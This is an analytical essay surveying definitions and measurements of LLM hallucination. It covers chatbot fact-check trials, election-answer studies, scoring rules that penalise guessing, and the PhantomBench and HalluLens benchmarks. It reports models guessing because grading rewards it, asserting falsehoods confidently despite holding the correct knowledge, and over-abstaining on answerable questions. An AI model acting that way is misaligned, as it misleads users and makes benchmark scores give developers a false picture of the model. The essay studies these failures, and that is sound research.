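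Asking daily also showed that a model may give a wrong answer one day and a right one the next, which a single test would miss. The answers vary because the model's output is partly random and its search results change. Each answer is true or false separately, so one correct answer is only weak evidence about what the next user will get.

In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked chatbots about viral claims just before it published its own articles on them. Reporters wrote a neutral question for each claim and put it to several Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. For example, ChatGPT identified a video game clip as real footage of Israeli missile defences, and Grok identified an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances as a photograph.

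Full Fact did not publish the number of questions it asked, so the 39 errors cannot be converted into a hallucination rate. The published list has 33 entries from before the articles appeared and six from afterwards. An entry can cover several models, so 39 is not the number of wrong answers either. For example, three Gemini models and ChatGPT all misdated the same video of a march, and the list counts this as one entry.

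After Full Fact published an article, the reporters asked the models again. Some models corrected their answers, often citing the article, but others did not. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then generated the false claim that he was not the mayor. The corrections show that the models can use a good source when one exists. They are poor evidence of any broader improvement, because Full Fact was grading the models against the same article they had found.

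### Chatbots' answers about the US midterms

NPR, the American public radio network, reported the other check in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the check, and its founder presented the interim results in Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). The researchers copied common searches word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and entered them into seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. The searches covered 63 close races for Congress and for governor. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers.

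In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers to questions about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day, so more than half of the faulty answers probably would not have kept anyone from voting. By Gardner's figures, about a third of Claude's answers were faulty, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Gardner's announcement does not give the size of the October sample, so it is hard to judge how precise the rates for individual services are.

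Across all the questions, including those about candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear factual error or a misleading claim. More than half of the answers in the larger group were therefore misleading without containing a clear factual error. Someone who judges by truth alone must either count a misleading claim as false, perhaps because of what it implies, or leave it out.

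When a service doesn't answer a voting question, it produces no falsehood, but the voter still lacks information such as the deadline. The services gave a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

The companies objected mainly to what both groups had tested. Google said Full Fact had reached outdated Gemini models through a developer channel that most people never use. OpenAI said the test did not reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience, and that the reporters had supplied links to social media posts when they could have supplied the pictures themselves. Anthropic pointed out that part of the election study had also used a developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's replies through that interface with those on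 the website and found them similar. Full Fact explained that outsiders cannot tell which version of a model people are using in an app. Outsiders can check whether an answer is true without the developer's help, but they need some help to know whether it is typical of what the public sees.

### The need for an outside authority

The main objection to this standard is that a checker can compare a claim only with a record, such as an encyclopedia, a government web page or a fact-checker's article, and not with the world itself. A summary can be checked against the text it summarizes, but Zhang and colleagues observe that there is no authoritative source for checking factual errors, and that choosing the best source for a given question can be quite hard.

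The record used to check a model's answers may itself be wrong. When OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions, the answers matched the key 94.4% of the time. After examining the mismatches, the company estimated that about 3% of the key was faulty. These faults matter little when a model gets 60% of the questions wrong, but when it gets only 5% wrong, they may account for a large part of its measured errors.

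The answer key may also be out of date. A key written in October 2023 would give £7,500 as the threshold for party donations. The threshold changed the next month, so models that gave the new figure would then be marked wrong. SimpleQA avoids this problem by using only facts that don't change, which excludes some of the facts voters ask about.

On political subjects, people dispute which record to use and which questions to ask. Issues & Insights (2026), an American opinion site, published the results of a 100-question test of how often chatbots repeat falsehoods from the left and from the right. One question was what share of American households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty on an average day. The correct answer in the key was less than 1%, based on a figure of 0.19% from the US Department of Agriculture, and every chatbot's answer matched it. The share of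 households where this happens at some point in a year must be at least as high and is probably much higher, so a politician who cites a larger number may be using a different measure. All the chatbots except Grok repeated more falsehoods from the left than from the right. Even if every answer in the key is correct, that result depends on which falsehoods the test's designers chose to include from each side.

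Defenders of the standard can reply that a checker needs only a named and dated reference, not a final authority. "False" then becomes "false according to the Electoral Commission's thresholds in June 2024", and anyone who doubts the verdict can look up the source and regrade the answer. Good evaluations already work this way. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* used 100 questions with answers verified by named fact-checkers. Full Fact publishes its questions and its own answers in an appendix, and FActScore relies openly on Wikipedia. A faulty answer key doesn't refute the standard either, since Haas and colleagues could correct SimpleQA's key only because there were facts it had got wrong.

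The reply works, but it narrows what the scores mean. A FActScore is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, so a true detail about a minor politician's childhood counts against the model if Wikipedia leaves it out. That looks much like a test of faithfulness to a document the model may never have received as input. The two tests differ when the document is wrong, because someone checking for truth should then correct it or find a better one, while someone checking a summary still uses it as the reference.

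For a voting deadline or a birthplace, a better source usually exists and people rarely dispute it, so a dated reference is enough. A dated reference helps least with breaking news. The picture of the ambulances was already fake when Full Fact asked Grok about it, but the charity had not yet published the article that readers could have used to check the answer.

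## The view that the error is claiming without grounds

Some researchers think grounds matter more than truth, and that a model errs when it asserts something without adequate grounds. On this view, a lucky guess is an error, but a false claim is not if the best available evidence supported it. Nor is it an error for a model to say "probably" when that honestly reflects its uncertainty. People can also ask whether an answer had a good basis before they can establish whether it is true, which may take hours when the question is about breaking news.

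Suppose a model has learned nothing about a woman's birthday and answers "7 March", which has about one chance in 365 of being right. If she was born on that day, someone who judges by truth alone has to mark the answer correct, although guessing this way will produce a wrong date for almost everyone else. Suppose another model has learned only that she left school in 1974, and replies that she was probably born in the mid-1950s. If she was born in 1949 and left school late, the reply still described the evidence fairly.

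The view also gives developers a more practical target, because a model can, at least in principle, answer only when the evidence is good enough. No speaker can follow the rule "say only what is true", since some well-supported claims turn out to be false.

### Definitions based on grounds

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose a standard that is based on truth but comes close to requiring grounds. They want AI systems to avoid falsehoods, but because nobody always knows what is false, their standard targets statements that are "unacceptably likely to be false". A system cannot always recognise such statements, so they would penalise only negligent ones, which the system could feasibly have recognised as too likely to be false.

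An assessor judging negligence would consider what information the system had, how well current AI can understand the topic, and what standard of evidence applies to the subject. It doesn't matter why the system made the statement. A statement that is more than 50% likely to be true can still be negligent if its wording suggested much more confidence than was justified.

Evans and colleagues considered a simpler rule, that an AI system should state only what it believes, but decided it was not enough by itself. Outsiders may be unable to tell what a system believes, or whether it believes anything. The rule could also backfire, because training that rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood might produce a system that believes the falsehood.

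In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) define a hallucination as a statement, made without qualifying language, that a human expert judges incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. A statement is unverified if the model cites no source for it, or cites one that cannot establish whether it is true.

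Their allowance for qualifying language is generous. It covers saying that some symptoms "could be" signs of either of two illnesses, which is a real hedge, but it also covers advice to consult a healthcare provider. "You have psoriatic arthritis. Please consult a doctor" asserts the diagnosis as firmly as it would without the second sentence.

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on hallucination, uses the term "procedural hallucination" for a response whose statements are all true but which the model reached through flawed reasoning or without a proper basis in its training data. Li and colleagues count this as an error because the model was right only by coincidence and will be unreliable elsewhere.

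They also give a formula, which doesn't quite match that description. It tests whether any single training text supports any of the response's statements. A birthday that the model guessed passes if it happens to appear in an obituary in the training data, even if the model learned nothing from the obituary. The formula also ignores the input, so it can count a correct date as an error when the model read it on a web page it had just retrieved.

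Huang and colleagues' category of "factual fabrication" has two subtypes. The first, unverifiability, covers claims that no available source can confirm, such as the one about the Parisian tiger. The second, overclaim, covers claims that go further than the evidence or general opinion allows. Their example is a model's statement that the Eiffel Tower's construction is widely recognised as the event that sparked the global green architecture movement. No broad consensus supports this. The weaker claim that some writers see a connection would need much less evidence. Factual fabrication remains in use as a category, for example in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026).

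The surveys by Huang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues both count unverifiable claims as factual errors. An unverifiable claim may be true, so a concern for truth alone cannot justify this classification. It makes sense if whoever makes a claim must be able to support it, so both surveys rely partly on the view that claims need grounds.

The borrowed idea can be used to judge claim D, the made-up remark about the laboratory attributed to Marie Curie, which a test of truth alone cannot settle. All four definitions here count the claim as an error, though they disagree more about lucky guesses.

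| Definition | Claim D, Curie's private remark | A correct guess at a birthday, with no source cited |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues: negligent falsehood | Error, since so specific an invention is very likely to be false | Error, since it had 364 chances in 365 of being false |
| Norman and colleagues: unqualified and unverified | Error | Error |
| Li and colleagues: factual or procedural hallucination | Error of one kind if she said it and of the other if she didn't | Error if no training text gives the date |
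| Huang and colleagues: unverifiability | Error | No error, if a record confirms the date |

Claim D would still be groundless with "probably" added, because nothing suggests that the remark is probable. A model could safely write that no known record shows what Curie said in her room that evening, if it had reason to think so.

### Why rare facts lead to guesses

In Kalai and colleagues' theory, the share of birthdays that appear only once in the training text sets a lower limit on a base model's errors. This holds even though the model could have memorised those dates, because their share indicates how many facts it has never seen.

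Suppose a training text mentions birthdays ten times. Five mentions are of Einstein's, three are of Curie's, and two are in obituaries that each give a date found nowhere else. One-off mentions are therefore 20% of the total. By a method that Kalai and colleagues trace to Alan Turing, this share is also an estimate of the chance that the next mention will be of someone new. About a fifth of future questions will then be about people whose birthdays the model has never encountered. A base model imitates text in which writers usually state a date, so it will state one for these people too, and that date will almost always be wrong.

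The exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. If s is 20%, E is 364 wrong dates for each person and N is a billion, the two middle terms are each about half a percentage point. A model with no miscalibration of this kind would then get at least 18.9% of birthdays wrong.

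Calibration is a match between confidence and results. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. Pre-training tends to make base models well calibrated, because a model whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low predicts its training text less well. Later training can undo this. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards preferred responses, and less well calibrated afterwards.

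In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the theory with simulations. The error rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. They then deliberately made the model less calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which in some cases halved the errors. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that the theory can be put to practical use, because if a model is well enough calibrated, simple counts of its training data are enough to estimate how often it will err.

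Some errors have other causes. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, as the theory would suggest, since capitals appear many times in training text. Most published books and articles also appear many times, on publishers' pages, in CVs and in other works' bibliographies, yet models are notorious for inventing references. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that neural networks may be a poor way to store such details, compared with a database.

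None of this means that a finished product has to guess. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It answers questions from a fixed list, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system is badly calibrated in their sense because it does not imitate the way people write. They therefore needed a second explanation for why models keep guessing after developers have trained them not to.

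### Why grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might score "I don't know" lower than an answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so the grading affects how models behave.

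Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The examiner picks a threshold t and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, then:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if this is above zero, which means that p(1 − t) must exceed (1 − p)t. Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty therefore makes answering worthwhile exactly when the model's confidence is above the stated threshold.

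If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, and the *Nature* version corrects it.) An answer given with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 90% confidence the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6, so it should answer. If t is 0.9, the penalty rises to 9 points, and an answer given with 90% confidence has an expected score of 0.

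In a 2025 post on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's models on the factual questions of SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by correct answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors. If a correct answer earned 1 point, an error lost 3 and an abstention scored 0, o4-mini would average −2.01 points per question and the newer model −0.56. Both would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, although neither had been told about a penalty.

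### Tests of the scoring rule

For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison twice, first without stating a scoring rule and then with an instruction to make a best guess. Without the rule, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and left 63.2% unanswered. With the instruction to guess, it answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Answering about another 62% of the questions raised its score by only about 6 percentage points. If its other answers stayed much the same, fewer than one in ten of the added guesses were correct, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

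They also tested a simple way of reducing errors on four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model answered a question twice, independently, and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. This check lowered every model's share of correct answers, so a developer who looked only at that share would reject it. When the question stated a 1-point penalty for errors, the check raised every model's score.

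| Model (February 2026) | Share correct, no rule stated: without → with the check | Average score, 1-point penalty stated: without → with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

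Other researchers have tried to train models to follow such rules. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that most earlier methods build in one fixed attitude to risk, so the model cannot be more cautious for a doctor than for a quiz player. Wu and colleagues had earlier put the threshold in the question, but their model did not learn to behave differently at different thresholds. The 2026 paper presents a method that teaches a model to adjust its decisions to the stated threshold.

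A model that followed the rule perfectly would still need to know the threshold, and Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state one. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error would cause, but that harm varies with the question and the person asking. Evans and colleagues similarly expect the acceptable risk of falsehood to differ between contexts. On the view that grounds matter, someone must therefore decide how much evidence is enough for each kind of claim, such as a bus timetable or a drug dose.

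### Questions about things that do not exist

A direct way to test whether a model claims things without grounds is to ask it about something that nobody has ever described. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 terms and names for such things by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", "levamisole dermatitis" and "Delta Air train crash". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, then asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place.

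Another model judged whether each reply abstained, for example by expressing doubt that the thing exists. The hallucination rate is the share of all queries on which the tested model did not abstain. This method requires no answer key because any information about a nonexistent thing counts as an error. Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, six of them on the full set. Those six had an average rate of 16.2% on questions about whether the thing exists and 33.4% on questions about what it means.

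The table gives rates for some of the models on a smaller set of about 1,000 invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

The difference between the first two columns is relevant to negligence. Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely accepted that an invented term existed when asked whether it did, but it explained the meaning of about two in five. The model could therefore have detected the problem for many of these terms, and whether it did depended on how the question was worded. This is close to what Evans and colleagues mean by a falsehood that a system could feasibly have recognised.

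The benchmark also shows that a model can meet the standard by abstaining too often. Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models had the lowest rates on the full set, but they also tended to abstain more often when asked about common things that do exist. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case, a system that never says anything false because it makes no statements. A useful test of grounds has to include questions that the model ought to answer.

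Abstaining does not make the rest of a reply reliable either. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11, about 17%, contained invented or incorrect information about something related. In one, Mistral 7B correctly doubted that the Delta Air train crash had happened, but then described a collision involving a shuttle train at Los Angeles airport.

Results on invented terms should help show how models handle real but obscure things, such as little-known diseases or minor historical events. Across models and question types, abstention on invented things correlated strongly with abstention on rare real ones (0.78) and only weakly with abstention on common ones (0.31). The results are less informative about chatbots connected to a search engine, which often abstain after finding no matches. A few of the "nonexistent" items may exist, since a web search flagged 4.6% of the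 items in a follow-up check, but removing them did not change the findings.

### Whose grounds count

So far "grounds" has covered both the evidence a model absorbed in training and the evidence it can show a reader. A claim can have the first without the second. A model that writes that Curie was born in Warsaw has probably learned it from many texts, so Evans and colleagues would find no fault. But if it cites no source, the claim is unverified in Norman and colleagues' sense, and is a hallucination if their definition is read literally. The same would be true of most sentences in an ordinary chatbot reply.

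That is too strict for Curie's birthplace, but there is a good reason to ask models to show their evidence. If a model states Curie's birthplace and her private remark in the same confident tone, readers can't tell which claim is supported by evidence. Norman and colleagues' own examples are medical diagnosis and voting rules, where a reader may act on a claim immediately and a source would let them check it first.

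A source can give the reader grounds for a claim only if it is real and relevant, which rules out court opinions like those that ChatGPT made up and lawyers cited in *Mata v. Avianca*. A model connected to a search engine might answer from its parameters and then attach a page that seems to fit. The page may give the reader adequate grounds even though it didn't influence the answer.

Readers can sometimes have grounds for believing a claim without seeing a source. People accept a dentist's advice without asking for references, because dentists are usually right about teeth. If a model's unhedged answers about geography were right 99% of the time, and its users knew this, they would have a fairly good reason to believe the next answer. For voting rules, Gardner's figures show a much worse record, so a voter needs to check the official page.

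It seems best to ask for both kinds of grounds, but for different purposes. What a model learned helps to determine whether its developer should have prevented a claim, while the evidence it can show and its track record help to determine whether a reader should rely on the claim. A correct answer with no source may be supported by what the model learned and still give a reader too little reason to rely on it.

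### Whether confidence can stand in for justification

Kalai and colleagues' rule depends only on whether the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, not directly on its evidence. This works if confidence is high when the evidence is good and low when it is poor. The wording of answers is a weak guide to whether this condition holds. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged more of their wrong answers (24.7%) than their right ones (11.1%), but 40.2% of unhedged answers were still wrong.

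Some of the questions in that study left out information needed to answer them, such as which person or place the user meant. A model that answers such a question has to make an assumption. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers (5.7%) stated the assumption or mentioned the missing information first, and 52.0% of the answers were wrong. The answers that did neither were overclaims, because the evidence supported at most a conditional answer, such as "if you mean this one, then…".

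Researchers can also measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it computes rather than its wording. This helps with ordinary guesses, but *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models sometimes give wrong answers with high certainty even though they hold the correct knowledge. A rule that tells a model to answer when it is confident will not prevent these errors. In such cases the model had grounds for the right answer and asserted something else, which is arguably worse than guessing.

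*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates confident errors of this kind from the rest by asking the same question in about ten wordings. If any wording produces the right answer, the knowledge was accessible; otherwise, the model probably lacked it. The paper counts only confident wrong answers as hallucinations, which excludes expressions of uncertainty and lucky guesses. Of the researchers it surveyed, 95.8% agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only 16.7% reported having done so in their own work.

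Good calibration would make a model's confidence more informative, but it is not the same as having grounds. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could be wrong every time and still have no calibration error if it gave each answer 0% confidence. In the 2025 paper, they imagine a model saying it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday, which is the right confidence but a useless reply. Calibration also describes groups of claims, so a model that is right about 70% of the minor politicians in a test, and gives 70% confidence for each, is calibrated overall even if it knows some of them well and is guessing about the others.

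Nobody can check a model's confidence in an unverifiable claim. To find out whether a model is right about 90% of the time when it says it is "90% sure", researchers compare many such claims with the facts. They can't do this for claims about what Curie said alone in her room, because there is no record of it. They could test the model on private remarks recorded in diaries and assume that it behaves similarly elsewhere. But the model could have learned about those remarks in training, so the results would probably overstate its reliability on unrecorded ones.

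Repetition in training text can also make a model confident in a false claim. If the text states a thousand times that Edison invented the light bulb, the model may assign the claim a probability above any confidence threshold an examiner is likely to set, and so assert it. Evans and colleagues would excuse a system that had only misleading information. But the training text almost certainly includes accurate histories of the light bulb as well, so a capable model could have detected the disagreement, and its unhedged answer is probably negligent by their test.

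## The view that the error is a departure from the training data

Some researchers think a checker should compare a model's claims only with its training data and its input, since the model has no other source of information. On this view, a model that repeats a mistake from its training text has learned what it was given, so the fault lies in the text. The model is at fault when it gets a fact wrong that the text states correctly.

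In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue for this view and offer a benchmark based on it. They define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and use "factuality" for the separate question of whether a claim matches the world. Under these definitions, a false answer that agrees with the training data and the input is a failure of factuality but not a hallucination.

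Bang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the latest Summer Olympics. Suppose a model's training text ends in 2023 and the model names the Tokyo Games. That answer agrees with the text, but it became false when Paris held the Games in 2024. Training the model to be more careful would not help, because nothing in its data shows that the answer is out of date. It needs newer text or a search engine. A model that invents a host city needs a different remedy, such as training to abstain when it is unsure, which would reduce its errors without teaching it new facts. Bang and colleagues want separate benchmarks for the two problems because the remedies differ.

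They also argue that the training data is a more stable reference than the world. People dispute some facts, and others change, but the text used to train a particular model stays the same.

### Contradicting the data and going beyond it

An older encyclopedia definition describes a hallucination as an assertion by an AI that is "unjustified by its training data". The phrase covers two kinds of claim. The claim that Marie Curie won the 1911 Peace Prize contradicts the training data, assuming the data includes a list of winners. The made-up remark about preferring the laboratory probably contradicts nothing in the data, but no text there supports it.

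Bang and colleagues count both as errors. "Inconsistent" suggests a contradiction, but one of their three tests uses questions about things that do not exist, where the model has no text to contradict. They call all departures from the training data "extrinsic hallucinations", borrowing a term that summarization researchers use for additions to a source document. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, extends the term further, to output inconsistent with "training data or reality". Under this broader definition, the Tokyo answer is a hallucination because it is inconsistent with reality.

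If everything beyond the training data is an error, some true claims are errors too. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) openly accept this in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, where they count a correct fact as a hallucination if the training data does not support it. The definition suits their purpose of measuring what models had learned from particular documents. It looks too strict as a general standard, because if a model correctly multiplied two long numbers that nobody had multiplied before, the answer would count as an error simply because no document contained it.

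A supporter of the view can reply that the product follows from rules of arithmetic that the training text contains. The data would then support whatever follows from it as well as whatever it states. This standard is more sensible but much harder to apply, because a checker can search for a statement more easily than for everything that implies it.

In using the word "unjustified", the view also resembles the demand for adequate grounds, but the two differ over how much evidence is enough. Bang and colleagues do not count a claim as an error if any part of the training data supports it, whereas someone who asks for adequate grounds would weigh that part against the rest of the data.

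### The three HalluLens tasks

For the short questions, Bang and colleagues started from 44,754 Wikipedia pages, which they assumed most advanced models had trained on. They sorted the pages into ten levels of difficulty by how closely other pages link to each one, a rough guide to how often its subject appears in training text. They drew 500 pages from each level and picked a section of each page at random. A language model wrote a question that the section could answer, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951, and then extracted the answer. If it could not find an answer, it wrote another question.

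This produces 5,000 questions, and anyone who runs the benchmark can generate a fresh set. A fixed set tends to leak into the training data of later models, which can then memorise the answers. Scores varied little between sets, with an average standard deviation of about 1 percentage point or less over three runs.

The second task has 250 questions that need answers of at least a paragraph, such as one about the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion. As in FActScore, a model checks each claim in an answer against passages from Wikipedia. The third task asks about 9,950 things that do not exist. Most are animals, plants, bacteria and medicines with names made by mixing real ones, and the rest are businesses, events and products that language models made up. As in PhantomBench, any description of such a thing counts as an error.

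Language models also did the judging, and the team measured how reliable they were.

| Task | Error counted | Accuracy of the judge, or its agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions | A wrong or unverifiable answer | 96.67% on whether the model abstained, 95.56% on whether the answer was right |
| Long answers | A claim that the Wikipedia passages do not support | 76.8% |
| Nonexistent things | A reply that accepts the thing as real | 94.77% |

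When people checked 250 answers in the answer key for the short questions, they found that 2.8% were not fully correct. The long answers are the weakest part of the benchmark, since almost a quarter of the verdicts differed from those of human judges. In 15.4% of the cases examined, the system failed to retrieve relevant evidence that people could find in Wikipedia. Another 5% of claims could not be settled from Wikipedia, and the benchmark counts such claims as hallucinations.

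### Fewer errors or more answers

Since Wikipedia contains the answer to every short question, Bang and colleagues regard abstaining on one as a fault too, which they call a "false refusal". They report the hallucination rate only over the questions that a model attempted. To get errors as a share of all questions, one multiplies that rate by the share attempted:

Llama 3.1 405B: 43.23% attempted × 26.84% wrong ≈ 11.6% of all questions

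GPT-4o: 95.87% attempted × 45.15% wrong ≈ 43.3% of all questions

The table adds two other models. All four date from 2024, and newer models have long since replaced them.

| Model | Abstained | Wrong, of questions attempted | Wrong, of all questions | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.77% | 26.84% | 11.6% | 31.62% |
| GPT-4o | 4.13% | 45.15% | 43.3% | 52.59% |
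| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.68% | 56.24% | 24.4% | 18.96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.09% | 48.37% | 8.2% | 8.73% |

GPT-4o made almost four times as many errors as Llama 3.1 405B, but it also gave far more correct answers. Under a scoring rule like Kalai and colleagues', Llama scores higher only if the penalty for an error is more than about two-thirds of the credit for a correct answer.

A model that often abstains may still answer badly when it does answer. Claude 3 Sonnet attempted the same share of questions as Llama 3.1 405B but made about twice as many errors. Llama 3.1 8B made the fewest errors of the four, mainly because it attempted only one question in six.

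The questions about nonexistent things show a similar pattern. Llama 3.1 405B accepted 6.88% of them as real and GPT-4o accepted 42.31%. Mistral 7B, which seldom abstained on any task, accepted 86.36%.

It is debatable whether a false refusal is a fault. A fact that appears once among trillions of words was barely available to the model, and Calderon and colleagues found that models often cannot recall facts they have stored. A model that cannot recall the name of MacArthur's successor does better to abstain than to guess, even if the name was in its training text. Developers can still use false refusals to see how much of the training text the model failed to use.

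### Wikipedia in place of the training data

HalluLens checks answers against Wikipedia as a substitute for the training data of the models it tests, because the leading developers keep that data secret. Its short-question task is therefore almost the same as a test of whether answers are true.

Suppose Wikipedia correctly dates a battle to 1642, but several hobby websites in a model's training data date it to 1643. If the model answers 1643, the HalluLens benchmark counts the answer as a hallucination. Under Bang and colleagues' definition it is not one, because part of the training data supports it. The benchmark cannot distinguish an invented date from one the model learned from a bad website, which is the distinction the definition was meant to draw. Its results would differ from those of a perfect test of truth only where Wikipedia, or the answer key made from it, is wrong.

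Bang and colleagues found that models rank in a similar order on SimpleQA, which tests truth, and on the short questions in HalluLens. About 80% of SimpleQA's questions come from Wikipedia. The team accepts that SimpleQA's error rate on attempted questions could serve as a rough measure of hallucination in their sense.

The definition does change the choice of questions. It rules out tests that depend on recent events, which a model cannot have learned about, and TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions that models pick up from people. A company that ranked its models by HalluLens would therefore not penalise one for giving last year's donation threshold. A developer can also match the test to the training data more closely than an outsider can, for instance by using the edition of Wikipedia that its model trained on.

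### Training text that contradicts itself

Even a developer with all the training data would find contradictions in it. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes an experiment that introduces them deliberately. The researchers continued a model's training on pairs of biographies that were identical except for one detail, then had the model complete sentences such as one about where Niels Cavalli studies. If the two biographies name different universities, either answer agrees with part of the data. Under the rule that agreement with any part is enough, neither answer would be a hallucination, and only a third university would be.

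The rule becomes more lenient as the training set grows. A collection of billions of documents probably contains most of the common mistakes and many of the rare ones. If a single web page made the same error as the user's note about Curie, a model that stated, without any note, that she won the Physics prize in 1911 would not count as hallucinating. As Bang and colleagues point out, contradictory data can also lead to an answer that matches no part of it. That answer would still count as a hallucination.

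Fiction raises a related difficulty. The open training data of OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, includes fan fiction about hobbits. If a model had trained on the website that invented *Encanto 2* and then described the film as real, a search of the training data would find supporting text. A defender of the view can answer that a page of fans' ideas doesn't support the claim that the film exists. That seems right, but it requires the checker to judge what kind of document each source is. It is then hard to see why a careless website should count as much as an encyclopedia, and the view becomes a requirement that claims have adequate grounds.

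### What a search of the training text can show

A few developers publish their training data, and researchers have built tools to search it. The search engine in *Infini-gram* (2024) keeps a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow each one, so looking up a phrase is much like looking up a word in a dictionary. Its indexes cover 5 trillion tokens. On one collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, it counts a phrase in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

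*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extended this engine to trace whole responses from OLMo models. The tool finds the longest stretches of a response that appear word for word in the model's training data, keeps those that are long or contain unusual words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The search covers all 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training and takes about 4.5 seconds. In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool found the same words in the training data and gave the address of a web page containing them, so a user could judge the source.

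A match of this kind shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model got them from that document. The document might also quote a claim in order to deny it. The OLMoTrace team warns users not to treat matching documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

The absence of a match shows even less. Text that gives Curie's prizes as 1903 and 1911 implies that she won them eight years apart, even if no document states the interval. Rewording can also hide a source. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace often fails to rank the true source of a code snippet first after the variables are renamed, because each new name breaks up the matching text. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports a search of eight large training collections for 19 strings from the study's test questions and answers.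 The search found only one, but the paper acknowledges that such checks cannot prove that a model was never trained on the material.

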